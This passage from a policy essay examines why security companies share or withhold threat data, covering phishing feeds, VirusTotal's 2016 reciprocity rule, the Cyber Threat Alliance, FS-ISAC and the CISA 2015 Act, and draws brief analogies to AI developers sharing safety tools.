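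*Reading the Tea leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared a broader range of public and commercial feeds and also reported "significant limitations and challenges" in using such data for defence.

Phishing feeds overlapped more. In their April 2008 talk, Moore and Clayton compared PhishTank with one company's private feed. Of the ordinary phishing sites, 5,711 appeared in both, 2,585 only in PhishTank and 3,019 only in the company's feed, an overlap of about half. PhishTank still wasn't a full substitute for the private feed. Volunteers reported sites about as early as the company did, but PhishTank confirmed them about 16 hours later on average because volunteers voted on them first.

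Low overlap means that no single buyer sees most of the known threats. If six feeds of equal size share nothing, a company that buys one sees a sixth of the threats they list. Overlap can also give a rough idea of how many threats nobody has listed. The company had 5,711 of PhishTank's 8,296 sites, or 69%. If PhishTank's sites were a random sample of all phishing sites, this suggests that the company was missing about three in ten of the total. By the same reasoning, each vendor in the 2020 study would have had about 4% or less of the indicators for the 22 groups.

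However, feeds are not random samples. Everyone finds the most conspicuous sites, which increases overlap and makes coverage look better than it is. PhishTank contained 73% of the sites in its and the company's combined feeds, but only about 35% once Moore and Clayton added other feeds. Vendors with customers in different countries or industries will overlap less, which makes coverage look worse. Two vendors may also detect the same attack through different addresses, because attackers can change addresses easily. A vendor could therefore stop most attacks on its own customers even if its feed overlaps little with its competitors' feeds. The phishing study avoids part of this problem by counting only sites aimed at each company's own clients.

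Customers may not be pushing vendors to improve their coverage. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid feeds and found that poor coverage bothered them less than expected. They cared most about using their analysts' limited time well. If other customers feel the same way, a vendor that pooled its data would lose less business than it fears, so V would be low. R would also be low, because the better coverage the vendor received in return would attract few customers.

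*Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) studied a community that pooled threat data during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing detection systems had already identified 58.4% of the web domains on the group's blocklist when the group listed them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. Pooling therefore seems to have added most where the threat was new and established companies had not yet caught up. These figures measure how much of the information was new, not how many attacks it prevented.

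Take-down companies still advertise their speed. Netcraft's *Your Phishing Takedown Program Looks Active. But Is It Protecting Anyone?* gives a median of 33 minutes for removing phishing threats. A company can calculate such a figure only for sites it has found. Take-down companies did the same in 2008 and estimated that they removed sites within hours, while Moore and Clayton measured averages of several days. Some companies do now share data. *Stronger through sharing* (Sierra, 2025) describes how PhishFort, an anti-phishing company, gives verified data to Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists. Spamhaus distributes warnings and doesn't compete for take-down contracts, so PhishFort probably gives up less than it would by sharing with a direct competitor.

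### Would compulsory sharing weaken detection?

Moore and Clayton recommended that take-down companies exchange their unverified feeds. Each company would pick out the sites that imitated its own clients and still charge for checking and removing them. Antivirus companies had exchanged malware samples since the early 1990s, and Moore and Clayton thought banks, as the paying customers, could demand something similar. When the researchers presented the idea at an industry meeting, the companies agreed that sharing would speed up removal but didn't want to share without payment.

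Eric Olson, a vice president at the take-down company Cyveillance, objected in a comment on the blog that the proposal would make banks less safe. Finding phishing sites quickly takes technology, staff and expertise. If the best companies had to give the results to weaker competitors, he argued, they would move their money and people to other products, leaving banks with the least competent suppliers.

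A hypothetical example shows when Olson would be right. Suppose two companies each find 60% of the sites that imitate any given bank, and their finds are statistically independent. Without sharing, each removes 60% of the sites aimed at its clients. With sharing, each removes 84%, because only 40% × 40% = 16% escape both. If free riding led both companies to cut back until each found only 40%, each would still remove 64% with sharing. Both would have to cut their detection rates by more than a third before their clients were worse off than without sharing.

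Required sharing can leave clients less protected if it drives a strong company out of the market. Suppose that a strong company finds 80% of sites and a weak one finds 40%, and that together they would find 88%. If the strong company quits because it has to share, its former clients' protection falls from 80% to 40%, and the weak company's clients are no better off. Olson's argument therefore depends on the best companies leaving or cutting back very sharply.

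In his Light Blue Touchpaper reply, *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?*, Moore agreed that free riding was a concern but cited research suggesting that it would not drive out all the best companies. He also pointed out that competition without sharing had roughly doubled the lifetimes of phishing sites. Neither side had evidence from take-down companies that had tried sharing. The phishing study measured the harm from sites that companies didn't tell each other about, and it assumed that companies would put the same effort into finding new sites if they shared. It did not test any arrangement for sharing.

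The same objection applies more to some AI safety tools than to others. A developer that has to watermark its text under EU law will have a detection key whether or not it has to let others use the key. But no law makes a developer pay people to label thousands of examples of harmful content, and one that had to give those examples to competitors might well collect fewer.

Moore answered Olson by proposing a club in which companies that receive more than they give pay the others. All members would send their feeds to a trusted third party, which would record who reported each site and when, and pass everything on immediately. Suppose 500 sites imitate a client of A, and A finds 400 of them while B finds the other 100. Another 500 imitate a client of B, and B finds 300 while A finds the other 200. A has given B 200 useful sites and received 100, so B pays A an agreed fee for the difference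 of 100. The fee raises R for the company with the better detector and gives it a reason to keep investing.

The payments would also create new reasons to cheat. A company could copy sites from the shared feed and claim to have found them itself. Moore suggested planting a few false addresses in the feed to catch this. A reader pointed out that a dishonest member could set up phishing sites and then "discover" them, and another warned that members might submit masses of untested addresses, hoping some would prove useful. An auditor might detect both, but Moore acknowledged that the club would still need some basic trust among its members.

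A commenter from PhishLabs, another anti-phishing company, raised a problem that payment alone would not solve. Take-down companies often get spam data from internet providers under contracts that forbid them from sharing it. The club might have to start with sites its members had found on their own, or persuade the internet providers to change the contracts.

By 2011 Moore had co-written a protocol for such paid exchanges, and he and Clayton had become more critical of their original proposal. In *Ethical Dilemmas in Take-down Research*, they wrote that the proposal had been academic naivety at best, and that at worst they had been wrong to publish it without further explanation, because the controversy had drawn attention away from their measurements.

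## Which membership rules made security rivals share?

Moore's club would have charged companies that received more than they gave. Elsewhere in the security industry, rivals already belonged to clubs where members contributed data instead of paying. Such a club needs a reciprocity rule, which makes a member's access depend on its contribution, and someone to check the contributions.

### Why antivirus companies exchange samples

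By 2008, antivirus companies had been sharing malware samples with one another for about 15 years, but companies that took down phishing sites kept their lists of those sites to themselves. Differences between the two businesses may explain why.

A vendor that receives a malware sample still has to analyse it, write a rule that recognises it and its variants, and make sure the rule doesn't block harmless programs. Two vendors with the same samples can therefore sell products of very different quality. A phishing address needs much less work, because a company only has to check the page and write to the host. Take-down companies also sold their lists of phishing addresses, so V was higher for them.

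The return, R, was probably more even among antivirus companies than among companies that fight phishing. The same malicious program can attack any vendor's customers, so most samples are useful to every vendor. But a phishing site usually imitates one bank, and its address is useful mainly to the company under contract with that bank. In Moore and Clayton's study, company A overlooked far more sites than company B, so swapping addresses would mainly have helped A.

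Customers could also judge antivirus products more easily. Testing firms such as AV-TEST score products on how much malware they detect, whereas a bank had no simple way to learn which sites its take-down company had missed.

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) runs a sample exchange called RTTL. AMTSO encourages each member to submit at least 200 malicious samples a day in return for full access to the feed. The feed includes samples from independent researchers and from the national and regional centres that respond to cyberattacks. AMTSO checks the samples and contacts members who send ones of little value. By its own figures, about 90% of submitted samples are malicious, and nearly a third of the threats appear in RTTL before anywhere else.

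AMTSO's quota of 200 is low for a large vendor. VirusTotal, a much bigger collection, was receiving about 400,000 suspicious files a day in 2016. The quota gives companies a reason to contribute something, but it doesn't make a large company contribute in proportion to its size.

### VirusTotal's 2016 rule

VirusTotal is a Google-run website where anyone can upload a suspicious file and see which of many antivirus scanners flag it as malicious. The antivirus companies that supply the scanners receive the uploaded files as new samples. Companies could also pay to receive the scanners' results in bulk, and some did so without supplying a scanner.

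Those verdicts were valuable to a company with weak detection. Suppose 40 scanners examine a new file and 30 flag it as malicious. A company that knows nothing about the file can block it and will usually be right. Raimund Genes, chief technology officer of the established antivirus company Trend Micro, claimed that some smaller firms used VirusTotal's data in place of their own malware pattern files, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *VirusTotal Changes T&Cs to Stop Abuses*.

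On 4 May 2016 VirusTotal changed its terms so that a scanning company would receive other companies' verdicts only if it put its own scanner on the public site (*Maintaining a healthy community*, 2016). New scanners also needed a certificate or an independent review that followed AMTSO's testing practices. The rule did not affect access to the samples.

Supplying a scanner also exposes a company that has been copying its competitors' detections. Executives on both sides of the dispute told Reuters that some companies relied completely on VirusTotal and didn't want to share their analysis for fear of being found out (Arab News, *Software security suffers as upstarts lose access to virus data*, 2016). Once a scanner is on the public site, other vendors can see whether it recognises new files or only repeats earlier detections by competitors.

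VirusTotal made it less risky for honest companies to take part by protecting them from embarrassment. It forbids users to compare antivirus products by their results on the site or to use those results to discredit a vendor. It also explains that a scanner there may lack some of the full product's features, so the full product might have caught a file that the scanner missed. Both measures reduce C, the loss from sharing.

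Reuters' sources expected the rule to affect three well-known young companies, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cylance. A fourth, SentinelOne, said VirusTotal had cut it off against its will. All four either played down losing access or tried to negotiate terms, and each supplied a scanner within 14 months.

| Company | Response in 2016 | Scanner joined VirusTotal |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Negotiated with VirusTotal | 25 August 2016 |
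| Palo Alto Networks | Said it did not rely on others' verdicts | 7 March 2017 |
| SentinelOne | Called its exclusion a "non-event" | 15 March 2017 |
| Cylance | Gave up the verdicts rather than share its technology | 6 July 2017 |

The dates come from VirusTotal's announcements of August 2016 and March 2017 and its welcome to Cylance in July 2017. Cylance's decision to join is the most striking, because its chief executive, Stuart McClure, had said in August 2016 that losing the verdicts had "not impacted us at all" (Menn, 2016, *CrowdStrike, other cybersecurity firms integrating industry cooperative*). McClure also pointed out that companies outside the arrangement could still get samples. Palo Alto Networks (2016) told its customers it would still receive every file.

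The rule gave these companies a reason to join only if the verdicts were useful to them. But they may have had other reasons. CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, Dmitri Alperovitch, welcomed the chance to show people how well its detection engine worked, which was free publicity. Joining also became technically easier. SentinelOne had complained that VirusTotal offered no way to connect a product that detects malware by watching how programs behave. CrowdStrike and VirusTotal solved a similar problem together.

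The companies also seem to have kept much of their technology to themselves. CrowdStrike connected only part of its system. SentinelOne supplied a machine-learning engine that examines files, while its full product also monitored behaviour. VirusTotal listed Palo Alto's scanner as "Known Signatures", which suggests a tool for recognising familiar malware rather than the company's whole product. The companies could therefore get the verdicts without giving up much V.

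The rule's effect on the safety of ordinary users is much less clear, because the industry statements cited here don't measure how many attacks got through. Andreas Marx, the head of AV-TEST, predicted that products would detect less without VirusTotal. Cylance's research chief said many newer products were "simply not functioning right now", but he was talking about his competitors. SentinelOne and Palo Alto said they were unaffected, though they would presumably have told their customers that even if it were untrue.

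Older antivirus companies had pressed for the rule, and SentinelOne noted suspicions that they had organised a coup against newer rivals, although it admitted that nobody might ever know. A reciprocity rule can protect established companies from newcomers that can't meet it. VirusTotal at least asked for a working scanner rather than a large number of samples, which a company with few customers would struggle to collect.

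### How the Cyber Threat Alliance scores its members

Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, McAfee and Symantec started the Cyber Threat Alliance (CTA) in 2014 with a handshake agreement. Whitbey (2026), in *Happy 9th Anniversary, CTA*, recalls that security companies at the time guarded threat data closely as a competitive advantage. The CTA became a formal organisation in February 2017, when Cisco and Check Point joined as founders. Its president is Michael Daniel, formerly President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator.

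In Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it's good to share* (2017), Daniel said each member had to earn at least 10,000 points a day. An algorithm awarded five points for each "observable", such as a malicious address or file, that the CTA had not seen before, and another ten for each piece of context, such as who was behind the attack or which industry it targeted. A member could therefore meet the minimum with 2,000 new observables and no context, or with 400 that each came with two pieces of context. In return, contributing members could use the whole database and keep their own copy, which updated every five minutes.

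Some details may have changed since 2017. SOCRadar, a member company, describes the minimum as weekly. Brown (2026), in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More*, writes that another member, Trinity Cyber, contributes several thousand indicators a week and uses what other members share. Under the 2017 scoring, 5,000 new indicators with one piece of context each would earn 75,000 points, just above the minimum for seven days.

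The CTA had 12 members in 2017. It had 26 by the time members shared their 100 millionth observable, according to SC Media's *Cyber Threat Alliance CEO and former White House cyber czar*. The security company Seceon joined as a contributing member in November 2026 (Jarvis, 2026, *Cyber Threat Alliance Welcomes Seceon as Newest Member*). Daniel also told Roll Call that sharing had changed little despite doubts about the future of the 2015 Act (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

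Members accept the rule partly because they don't see their raw data as their product. In Palo Alto Networks' 2025 podcast *Frenemies With Benefits*, Daniel argues that almost no security company makes its money selling lists of indicators. Companies compete on how well they use the information, on their technology and on customer service. Better data makes each member more competitive, even though its rivals receive the same data.

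The podcast's host, Michael Sikorski of Palo Alto, who sits on the CTA's board, replied that there might be a few exceptions. Those exceptions matter because a company that sells its feed has more to lose by joining. Take-down companies sold their lists, and the vendors whose paid feeds Bouwman and colleagues compared sell theirs. The CTA therefore probably attracts companies for which V is already low, and its success doesn't show that the same rule would have persuaded the take-down companies.

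CTA members also get early notice of one another's research, sometimes a few days before publication. When a competitor describes a new attack, Palo Alto's customers immediately ask whether they are protected, and Sikorski says advance notice lets the company prepare. The competitor still gets the press coverage. Recipients must keep the research confidential until it is published, and Daniel suggests that a member that didn't would lose early access.

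Daniel's clearest example of a benefit is the 2017 WannaCry attack, in which malicious software spread around the world and locked people's files. At first everyone assumed it was arriving by email. On a call between CTA members, each company reported finding no such emails, so they began to look for another explanation. A single company could not have ruled out email so easily, because it might have missed the messages. The example shows that companies can also learn from what their rivals have not seen, though it is one story told by the head of the organisation rather than a measurement of the CTA's effect.

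The CTA tries to limit its members' cooperation to security. Every meeting starts with a statement about competition law, and members may not discuss products, prices or future plans. These rules address Gal-Or and Ghose's worry that companies could use joint security work to fix prices. Governments can't be members, so that companies don't suspect the CTA of acting for a government.

Members have also agreed on how to discuss flaws in one another's products. A member that has seen attackers exploit a flaw in a competitor's firewall can publish its findings without the competitor's consent, but it is supposed to warn the competitor first and avoid sensational language. The agreement makes openness less risky in much the same way as VirusTotal's ban on comparing products.

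### Why members of an ISAC can receive without giving

ISACs usually charge their members fees but don't require them to share data. The *Operating Rules* of FS-ISAC, the financial sector's centre, make access depend partly on a company's membership tier. Members decide what to report. *Rethinking FS-ISAC* (Liu, Zafar and Au, 2013) used a mathematical model to examine whether members would share anything under such rules.

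In the model, two financial companies each divide a fixed security budget between technology and a membership fee. Information from FS-ISAC makes the technology more effective but is useless on its own. A company that reports an attack on itself loses some of its customers' trust, and its competitor's reports make up for only part of that loss. Liu and colleagues tried three ways of setting the fee.

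| Basis of the fee | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| No fee | One company may do all the sharing, or neither shares |
| The company's total assets | As above, but the free rider may be the company with more to gain from sharing |
| The amount of information it requests | Neither shares |

Suppose there is no fee. A large bank finds it worth adding reports until the pool contains 80, while a smaller bank would stop at 50. Once the large bank has contributed 80 reports, the smaller one has no reason to add any.

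Charging for information can make companies even less willing to share it. In the simplified model that Liu and colleagues solved, FS-ISAC raises the price of full access as the pool grows, so a company buys the same amount of information however much anyone contributes. Sharing still damages customers' trust in the company but brings it no extra protection. Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to the three fees, none of which depends on how much a company shares.

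They propose replacing the fee with insurance. Each member pays a premium equal to the average expected loss of all members, receives everyone's information, and gets compensation if hackers break into its systems. Since the insurance covers a member's own expected losses, the member can save money only by reducing the premium, which it can do by sharing information that protects everyone.

But a premium based on the group's average loss gives a bank little reason to share. Suppose one of ten equal-sized banks has a report that would reduce each bank's expected annual loss by $100,000, or $1 million in total, but sharing it would cost that bank $300,000 in lost business. Without insurance, the bank would gain $100,000 from sharing and lose $300,000. With insurance, its premium would fall by the average saving, also $100,000, so it would still keep the report to itself.

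The better outcome in the paper depends on an undesirable side effect, which is that insured companies also spend less on their own security technology because each bears only a fraction of any extra loss. A discount of more than $200,000 for the report itself would change the bank's decision directly, and the other nine banks could fund it from the $900,000 they would save. However, FS-ISAC would need to judge what each report was worth, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much of its information a company discloses.

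They also simulated 100 companies over 120 months. Losses were sometimes higher in the first few months, because premiums used up money that companies would have spent on technology, and then fell as information accumulated. But the researchers assumed that insured companies would share information and the others would not. The simulation shows how shared information could reduce losses, but it doesn't test whether insurance would persuade companies to share.

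It is hard to say how many ISAC members contribute. The 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cited doesn't show this, because some of the companies that reported nothing to an ISAC may not have belonged to one. Reittinger, Grill and Pernul interviewed 15 security professionals for *Share and benefit* (2026) and described threat-data sharing between organisations as still limited. Neither source measures what proportion of today's members receive data without contributing any.

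Free riding may also be less of a problem in an ISAC than in the CTA. FS-ISAC had more than 7,000 members by June 2010, and many small banks and credit unions probably see few attacks that others haven't already reported. A quota would exclude some of the organisations that most need warnings. If an ISAC's main purpose is to spread warnings widely, a fee makes more sense than a reciprocity rule, provided enough members still have a reason to report attacks.

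### Padding, copying and sabotage

The CTA's 2017 scoring could reward contributions of little value. A member could reach 10,000 points by attaching three trivial pieces of context to each of 286 new addresses. The rule did prevent members from earning the five points by sending back observables that others had already submitted. Daniel expected to refine the scoring as the CTA learned which information its members found most useful.

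Counting submissions is a poor way to detect padding. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) compared a score based only on volume with one that also assessed the quality of each contribution. The quality score exposed members who sent low-value information, which the paper treats as a form of free riding. Scoring quality takes more work, though, and members may disagree about what is valuable. AMTSO relies partly on human judgement when it contacts people who send poor samples.

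Vendors had complained for years that competitors copied their detections from VirusTotal wholesale. VirusTotal tells antivirus companies not to adopt one another's verdicts without checking them, and it can cut off users who break its rules. Copying deprives the original company of some of the benefit of its work and spreads mistakes. If one scanner flags a harmless file and five others copy that verdict, the file seems to have six independent verdicts against it, although only one company has examined it.

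A company could exploit competitors' copying by altering a harmless file to look malicious and submitting it to the pool. Competitors that copied the resulting verdict might then block a program their customers needed. According to Arab News, Reuters reported in 2015 that at least one victim of copying had resorted to sabotage by planting false samples, which the accused company denied. Whether or not the accusation was true, a pool is safer if members check what they receive before acting on it.

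### What the lasting arrangements have in common

In the arrangements with a reciprocity rule, a company that contributes nothing loses something useful, but it doesn't always lose everything.

| Arrangement | Members contribute | They keep private | Without contributing, they lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMTSO's exchange | Malware samples | Detection rules and products | Full access to the feed |
| VirusTotal | A working scanner | How the scanner works | Other scanners' verdicts |
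| CTA | Observables and context | Their own analysis and products | Membership |
| FS-ISAC | A fee, and reports if they wish | Whatever they choose not to report | Nothing, if they pay |

Members mostly share raw material and keep the products they make from it. This lowers V and leaves each company with a reason to keep investing. VirusTotal is a partial exception because verdicts are closer to a finished product than samples are. That is probably why copying became such a bitter dispute there, and why VirusTotal restricted verdicts but kept supplying samples.

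Known members are easier to hold to a promise. The CTA, whose published member counts never exceed a few dozen, can tell competitors about unpublished research because everybody knows who has received it. FS-ISAC has thousands of members, so it can't rely on personal trust in the same way. VirusTotal combines the two approaches. Anyone can upload a file, but VirusTotal knows which companies supply scanners and receive the verdicts.

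Members also have to trust whoever runs the pool. The CTA is a nonprofit whose staff try to treat all members alike, but an operator doesn't have to be a nonprofit. Google owns VirusTotal, and most of VirusTotal's critics eventually joined, even though some had suspected it of favouring older vendors.

These features may make sharing easier without being enough to produce it. All the arrangements in the table have survived, and companies with little to lose were probably the most willing to join them. FS-ISAC has also lasted since 1999 without requiring contributions, whereas the food industry's ISAC closed because its members shared too little. An arrangement's survival shows that its members find it worthwhile, but they may still share little.

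AI developers could most directly copy the exchange of samples by sharing prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, since each company would still have to build its own defence. VirusTotal is a closer model for a watermark's detection key, which isn't raw material as those prompts are. A developer could supply a detector that gives verdicts, as antivirus companies supply scanners, and receive verdicts from other developers' detectors in return.

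## What do legal protection, public money and mandates add?

Security companies mostly set up their own groups for sharing threat data, but governments have also tried to encourage sharing. They can protect companies from legal trouble when they share, pay for common services, or order companies to report what they know. In the condition S + R > V + C, legal protection lowers C, the cost of sharing. Public money can cover part of C or add to R, the return. A mandate removes the owner's choice. None of the three reduces V, the advantage an owner loses when rivals get its tool.

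The main American experiment with legal protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act). It has the same initials as the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which runs a sharing programme under the Act.

### What the 2015 Act protects

Companies used to have legal reasons to keep quiet about attacks. CNAS's *America’s AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), an article from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, names several. A company that reported a weakness in its systems could expose proprietary information to competitors, attract an antitrust investigation or face a lawsuit from its shareholders. The 2015 Act works in four steps:

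1. A company identifies a "cyber threat indicator", such as a malicious address, or a "defensive measure", meaning a technique or device that detects, prevents or reduces a threat to a computer system.
2. It removes any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.
3. It shares the rest with other companies, the government or both. Sharing is voluntary.
4. If it has followed the rules, it receives the protections below.

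| Risk to the company | Protection |
|---|---|
| An antitrust case over exchanging information with a competitor | An exemption for exchanging threat data, but not for fixing prices or dividing up markets |
| A lawsuit over the sharing itself | Immunity, though a company that shares with the government generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's channel |
| A request that the government publish the data | An exemption from freedom-of-information law |
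| Punishment by a regulator that reads the data | A ban on using the data against the company in regulatory proceedings |

Suppose hackers break into a bank, and the bank sends a competitor the internet address they used. Customers can't sue the bank for sharing the address, and sharing it doesn't break antitrust law. But customers can still sue over the break-in, and the competitor still gets information that the first bank learned only by being hacked, without giving anything in return.

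The definition of a defensive measure covers some tools as well as data, such as a program that blocks attacks on a computer network. It probably doesn't cover a detector of AI-written text, because a synthetic essay doesn't threaten a computer system. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is harder to classify. CNAS argues that this uncertainty discourages companies from sharing what they know about AI threats, and notes that the government's guidance on the Act, updated in November 2025, does not mention AI.

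The antitrust exemption may have changed less than it seems. Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) calls the legal obstacles "a myth", because the two federal agencies that enforce US antitrust law had already said that properly designed exchanges of threat data don't break it. This data is technical and gives competitors no information about prices or output. But private parties can also bring US antitrust cases, and the agencies' statement doesn't bind them. A cautious legal department would therefore value an exemption written into law more than a policy statement.

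It is also hard to show that fear of the law kept companies quiet. CNAS cites the ILOVEYOU virus of May 2000, which infected an estimated 10% of all internet-connected devices. A financial-sector sharing organisation learned of it hours before the government did but did not directly alert the relevant agencies. CNAS attributes the lack of a direct alert to legal disincentives, but offers no evidence that the organisation's members were thinking about lawsuits, and they may simply have warned one another first.

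### What happened when the Act lapsed

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years and then failed to renew it in time. Its protections were not in force from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). These gaps are a natural experiment that might show what the law does. If companies share because the Act protects them, they should have shared less during the gaps.

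Supporters of the Act expected its expiry to sharply reduce the flow of threat information. CNAS quotes a legislative staffer's estimate that the drop would be "maybe" 80 to 90%. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), another think tank, reported that during the first lapse some companies said they would keep sharing, while others avoided the question.

In the best-known assessment since then, Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. His view is useful because he sees a lot of threat data, but it is a poor test of the forecast. The Act had been back in force for eight months when he spoke. He was describing what happened without a long-term extension, so his remark is better evidence about the effect of uncertainty over the law than about the effect of losing it. Alliance members must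 also contribute to stay in the group, so they have a reason to share whatever Congress does.

The CNAS article, which Daniel had co-written in March after both lapses, predicted that the volume, speed and breadth of sharing would "sharply decline" without the Act. The two positions are compatible if companies treat a short gap in the protections differently from a permanent loss. During the first lapse, companies had reason to expect the protections to return, and perhaps to cover the gap, because Senator Gary Peters had introduced a bill that would have made them retroactive. They could also rely on their existing contracts with one another.

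Daniel's caveat may matter more than his remark. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share, or existing ones from sharing more. An established member already has staff, software and contracts in place and will keep sharing unless it decides to stop, whereas a newcomer has to persuade its lawyers first. If the Act mainly influences newcomers, six weeks without it would barely change the amount of data shared, but several years of uncertainty could leave the sharing groups smaller than they would have been.

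The lapses are also hard to interpret because both came during government shutdowns, when many federal staff were not at work. A fall in sharing with the government could have come from either the lapse or the shutdown. Federal funding for a large sharing centre for state and local governments ended the day before the first lapse began. The government's published counts for its own sharing programme stop at the end of 2024, so there is no good data series to examine. The lapses make an immediate collapse of 80 to 90% look unlikely, but they don't rule out a fall of 10% or a slow decline.

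The loss of a different legal protection hints that law matters. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) legally protected joint discussions among several companies and the federal government until the Department of Homeland Security closed it in 2025. Critical infrastructure operators then "scaled back their engagement" because they feared that sensitive company data might become public, according to an FDD report described in American Banker's *US cybersecurity progress is 'slipping,' report warns*. But CISA was losing nearly a third of its workforce in the same period, so companies may have talked to the government less because fewer staff were available.

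### The fight over renewal

The Act expires again on 11 December 2026, the date set by a September funding bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). By late November, Congress had not agreed on a longer extension. The House had passed a defence bill that would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate's version contains no such extension.

Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for CISA 2015, refuses to support a long renewal unless Congress also stops federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict what people say. That demand has little to do with whether the Act works. Trump administration officials and 35 business groups want a simple extension. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) describes a letter in which the groups argue that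 AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, and that defenders' speed in sharing "depends on the legal certainty CISA 2015 provides". The groups represent the companies that receive the protection, so their support is good evidence that companies value it but weaker evidence that it makes them share more.

A law that lasts only a few months at a time is a poor basis for projects that take years to build. Before connecting its monitoring systems to a competitor's, an AI developer would want to know that the legal position will be the same when the work is finished.

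### Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA started Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016 to give companies and agencies a free way to exchange threat data under the Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, a participant signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects it to its security equipment. New indicators then pass automatically from machine to machine. CISA hides the name of the source. Participants receive the feed even if they never contribute.

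AIS therefore combined legal protection, public money and technical convenience, and lacked only a reciprocity rule. The figures in the table come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG).

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
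|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

An earlier audit, from September 2024, found that the volume of indicators fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. About four-fifths of that drop came in 2022, when one federal body that had been supplying about 9 million indicators left the programme. The recovery in 2024 also came from one participant, a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March and passed on data from its customers. It supplied 89% of the collection open to everyone and 83% of the one reserved for federal agencies. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million.

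Even that total may be too high. It adds the collections together, and the platform's share is about 4.4 million indicators in each of the two large ones. These are probably the same indicators, counted twice.

Half of the participants left between 2020 and 2021, but the volume fell by less than a fifth, which suggests that most of those who left had contributed little. Before the decline began, a 2020 audit by the DHS inspector general (DHS OIG) had attributed the programme's slow progress on information quality to the small number of participants that shared any indicators, late technical standards and a shortage of staff. Two years later, DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had reported more participants in 2019 and 2020 but had still made limited progress on quality.

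The 2024 audit attributed much of the drop in participation to CISA's failure to recruit and keep participants, which it had no strategy for doing, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues* reported that the agency spent $31 million on information sharing in 2021 and $35 million in 2022 but could not give auditors a detailed account of the money. By 2025 AIS was costing about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of its 105 participants.

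The data was also hard to use. AIS sent everyone "one all-inclusive feed", according to an earlier government report quoted in Mondaq's *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works But Barriers Remain*. A hospital would have to pick out the threats to hospitals itself. CISA officials told the inspector general that participants minded the amount of data less than the difficulty of sorting it, and that some preferred feeds made for their own sector. Taking part therefore brought little benefit even to those who only received data. The auditors asked 135 participants for their views, and ten replied, all from the private sector. Those ten found the service useful, but participants who had stayed and chosen to reply were likely to think well of it.

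The Internet Governance Project concludes from this record that the 2015 Act failed to increase sharing. That goes further than the evidence, because AIS is only one of the channels the Act protects. CNAS makes the same objection and credits the Act with the growth of ISACs, though it bases that credit largely on a letter from industry groups. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, says in *Implementation of CISA 2015* that companies had no readily available method of sharing threat information before the Act. This may be true of automated sharing with the government, but antivirus companies had already been swapping samples for more than 20 years, and the financial sector's ISAC dated from 1999.

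The record of AIS shows only that legal protection was not enough to keep companies in the program or make most of them contribute. The number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024, although the protection had not changed. A reciprocity rule would have dealt with the lack of contributions, but it might have driven away more participants, and it would not have fixed the unsorted feed.

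Federal agencies don't compete for customers, so V is close to zero for them, yet CISA officials reported that many were reluctant to share. Some would not spend staff time preparing data for outsiders, and others believed they had nothing unusual to offer. Even without rivalry and legal risk, sharing takes work and brings the contributor little benefit.

### Liability and information about AI

In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office took up the same question for AI in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). GAO reviewed research, interviewed officials, academics and companies, and held a several-day meeting of experts. Several experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for defenders who use AI. One of the report's 16 policy options is to improve the sharing of threat information.

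The experts also worried that uncertainty over liability is a main reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools voluntarily, Bureaucracy Times reports. They thought AI-specific threats were difficult to report under the 2015 Act because it predates generative AI. GAO suggests long-term liability protection as a possible remedy, but does not mention that the existing protection was due to expire three weeks after the report came out.

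Liability is probably a bigger concern for AI developers than for security companies. A list of prompts that make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon is information about the developer's own product, much like a car maker's file on a faulty part, whereas a malicious address is information about an attacker. The 2015 Act stops a claimant from suing a company for sharing threat data, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the claimant from using the company's internal records to show that the company knew of a fault.

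GAO's experts were giving opinions about motives, and liability is a respectable motive to mention. A company that withholds a tool to protect its lead has reason to cite liability instead. Sandhaus and colleagues suspected something similar when car companies cited privacy. If the tool's competitive value is the real obstacle, better liability protection will make little difference.

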